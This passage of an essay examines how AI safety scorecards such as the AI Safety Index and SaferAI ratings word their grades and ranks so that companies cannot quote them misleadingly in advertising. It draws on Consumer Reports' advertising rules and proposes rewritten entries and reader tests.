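Labels are harder to separate from a score because reporters like to repeat them. In October 2024, TIME repeated SaferAI's verdicts that Meta and Mistral had "very weak" risk management and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, opened by saying that companies were nowhere near strong risk management, "even the ones touting AI safety like Anthropic".

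The label has to describe the score accurately, however. In 2024 SaferAI called Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 "moderate", so Anthropic could have advertised itself as the only one of six companies to reach that level, even though its score was below half of the maximum. In July 2025 SaferAI gave the company 35% and called it "weak", which is much less useful in an advertisement. Stelling and colleagues explain that the first ratings covered all of a company's public documents and the later ones only its safety framework, so the change isn't evidence that Anthropic got worse.

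### Rules for advertisers, and corrections

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, has restricted the use of its name in advertising since 1936. Its *No Commercial Use Policy* forbids companies from using its ratings to promote products without written permission. Consumer Reports says it does this to make sure that any reference to its ratings is "accurate and not taken out of context".

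Consumer Reports now sells companies permission to mention its ratings in advertisements. According to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024), companies that pay must accept restrictions against cherry-picking, so their advertisements also show a product's flaws. Under similar terms, an AI company that wanted to cite its first place in the AI Safety Index would also have to show its D+ for existential safety.

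Such terms can be weak in practice. Mouse Print's *Consumer Reports Relaxes Its Non-Commercialization Policy* describes a Kia television advertisement that listed four models recommended by Consumer Reports. It also carried a disclaimer that Consumer Reports does not endorse products, in print so faint that, in the blog's view, virtually nobody could have read it. A rule that requires an advertisement to include certain information therefore also needs to specify the size and position of that information.

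A rater that sells permission also takes money from the companies it rates. One longtime subscriber who commented on Mouse Print's article accepted that companies could not buy good ratings but disliked "the appearance of impropriety". An AI rater could avoid this by giving permission for free.

A larger problem is that a rater usually cannot stop a company from saying that it came first. The rater can control its logo and, to some extent, its text, but American trademark law generally allows truthful references to a rating by name. MLCommons partly accepts this, since its guidelines permit accurate, factual mentions of official results. It asks people to report possible violations, but the guidelines specify no penalty.

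A contract would give raters more control over how companies use their results. The Future of Life Institute could ask companies that answer its survey to agree never to publish their rank without their overall grade and their grade for existential safety. Publishing the rank alone would then break the agreement, even if trademark law allowed it. However, four of the nine companies did not answer the survey in 2026, and the agreement would give the others a reason not to answer either.

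A rater can publicly correct misleading citations without a company's agreement. It could keep a page that lists each one with the company's sentence, an accurate version and the date the rater asked for a change. The main weakness is that a correction appears after customers have seen the claim, and usually reaches fewer of them. Finding misleading claims also takes staff, which someone running a website alone may not have.

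Readers can help raters find misuse. A reader told Mouse Print about the Kia advertisement, believing that it broke the old policy. His case shows that volunteers need to know the current rules. A short page on how to cite the scorecard would give them those rules, and the rater could point to a rule that a company had ignored instead of arguing about what the company's wording implied.

### Anthropic's entry, rewritten

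The wording on the left comes from the summer 2026 Index. The wording on the right reports the same findings but states the level in every part a company might quote.

| Part of the entry | Published wording | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind stay on top" | No company's safety practices are adequate |
| Grade | "C+" | C+, not adequate |
| Place | "again earns the highest overall grade" | The highest of nine inadequate grades |
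| Praise | "industry-leading transparency" | Publishes its model specification and system prompts |
| Failing | "Reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments" | Has weakened its promise to pause development |

The shortest quotable form is now "C+, not adequate", which someone can shorten to "C+" by dropping the last two words. "The highest of nine inadequate grades" is harder to trim, since a company would have to cut from the middle of the phrase, and anyone who checked the original would notice.

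The new praise describes something Anthropic does and leaves out the comparison. Anthropic could advertise it without misleading anyone, because it contains no claim about safety.

The word "inadequate" is no harsher than the institute's existing verdict that even the strongest performers are far from adequate. But putting the word beside a grade makes the institute more accountable for it, because Anthropic could reasonably ask what would count as adequate.

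A rater can also write sentences that no company would want to quote. Max Tegmark did this in the press release for the summer 2026 edition with the line "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", which Axios repeated. The line can't serve as a credential, but it also gives a buyer no information about the differences between companies, which the rewritten entry keeps.

### Testing the wording on readers

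The predictions above about what readers would learn come from reading the sentences, not from experiments. Psychologists and marketing researchers may have compared how people understand ranks and absolute grades, so raters should check for such studies before redesigning a scorecard.

A rater could also test its wording cheaply before publication. It could show the published entry to half of a group of readers and the rewritten entry to the other half, then ask them all, "Did the reviewers think this company's safety practices were good enough?" The correct answer is no. With about 770 readers in total, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level.

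The more useful test would show people only the part of the result that a company is likely to quote. If most readers of "C+, not adequate" understood that the company's safety was inadequate but most readers of "first of nine, with a C+" did not, printing the grade beside the rank would not be enough. Some people may see a C+ as a pass, which would be another reason to prefer words to letters.

### What the safer wording costs

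Ranks make good headlines, so a scorecard without them may get less coverage, though how much less is uncertain. Semafor and eWeek both wrote headlines about low scores without naming a leader, so bad grades can be news on their own. Grades may get less attention if they improve, because a finding that most companies are adequate is less newsworthy than a new company in first place.

News coverage of the ranking can also include the grades. The Independent gave the order of the top three in winter 2025 and reported in the next paragraph that no company had scored above a D for existential risk.

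Abolishing ranks would probably affect the companies at the bottom most. Fortune singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their bad grades in its coverage of the winter edition. If the institute reported only that all nine companies were inadequate, Mistral with 0.33 points would look no worse than Anthropic with 2.66, and Meta would have gained nothing from its recent improvement. Keeping the scores in the full table and removing the ranking from the first finding therefore makes more sense than abolishing ranks.

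Harsh grades might also make companies stop cooperating. The institute would then lose survey information that is hard to find elsewhere, such as whether a company's outside testers depend on it financially. But the evidence that low grades drive companies away is weak. Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all received a D in winter 2025. Meta and Z.ai answered the survey for the next edition, while xAI and DeepSeek did not.

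Lenient grading doesn't guarantee that developers will cooperate. Every graded system on one AILuminate results page is rated Good or Very Good, yet the page also lists models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia whose developers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. Listing these models was sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad grade without anyone noticing.

A threshold has a different drawback, since the rater must be able to defend it. One option is to borrow a legal standard. The institute's grading sheets set out relevant duties under the European code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only as context for reviewers, and the institute says they do not prescribe grading thresholds. The institute could report separately whether each company meets these duties. That would be easier to defend than its own threshold, though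 a company can obey the law and still not be safe enough.

The institute could also ask each reviewer a yes-or-no question: are this company's safety practices adequate for the models it is building now? It could then report the level of a company's practices, as in "none of seven reviewers judged Anthropic adequate," without requiring the seven to agree on where the threshold lies. Individual answers would stay confidential unless they were unanimous. Critics could still object to the choice of reviewers, as they can with the present grades. If two of the seven said yes, Anthropic might advertise that independent experts had judged it adequate, so the count would have to appear in the same sentence as the judgment.

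Making every result unquotable also carries a risk, because the institute relies on companies' wish for a good reputation. A company that can never quote its result has less reason to improve it. Raters can give companies narrower facts to advertise. If Anthropic can advertise that it publishes its model specification and system prompts, for example, it has a reason to keep publishing them.
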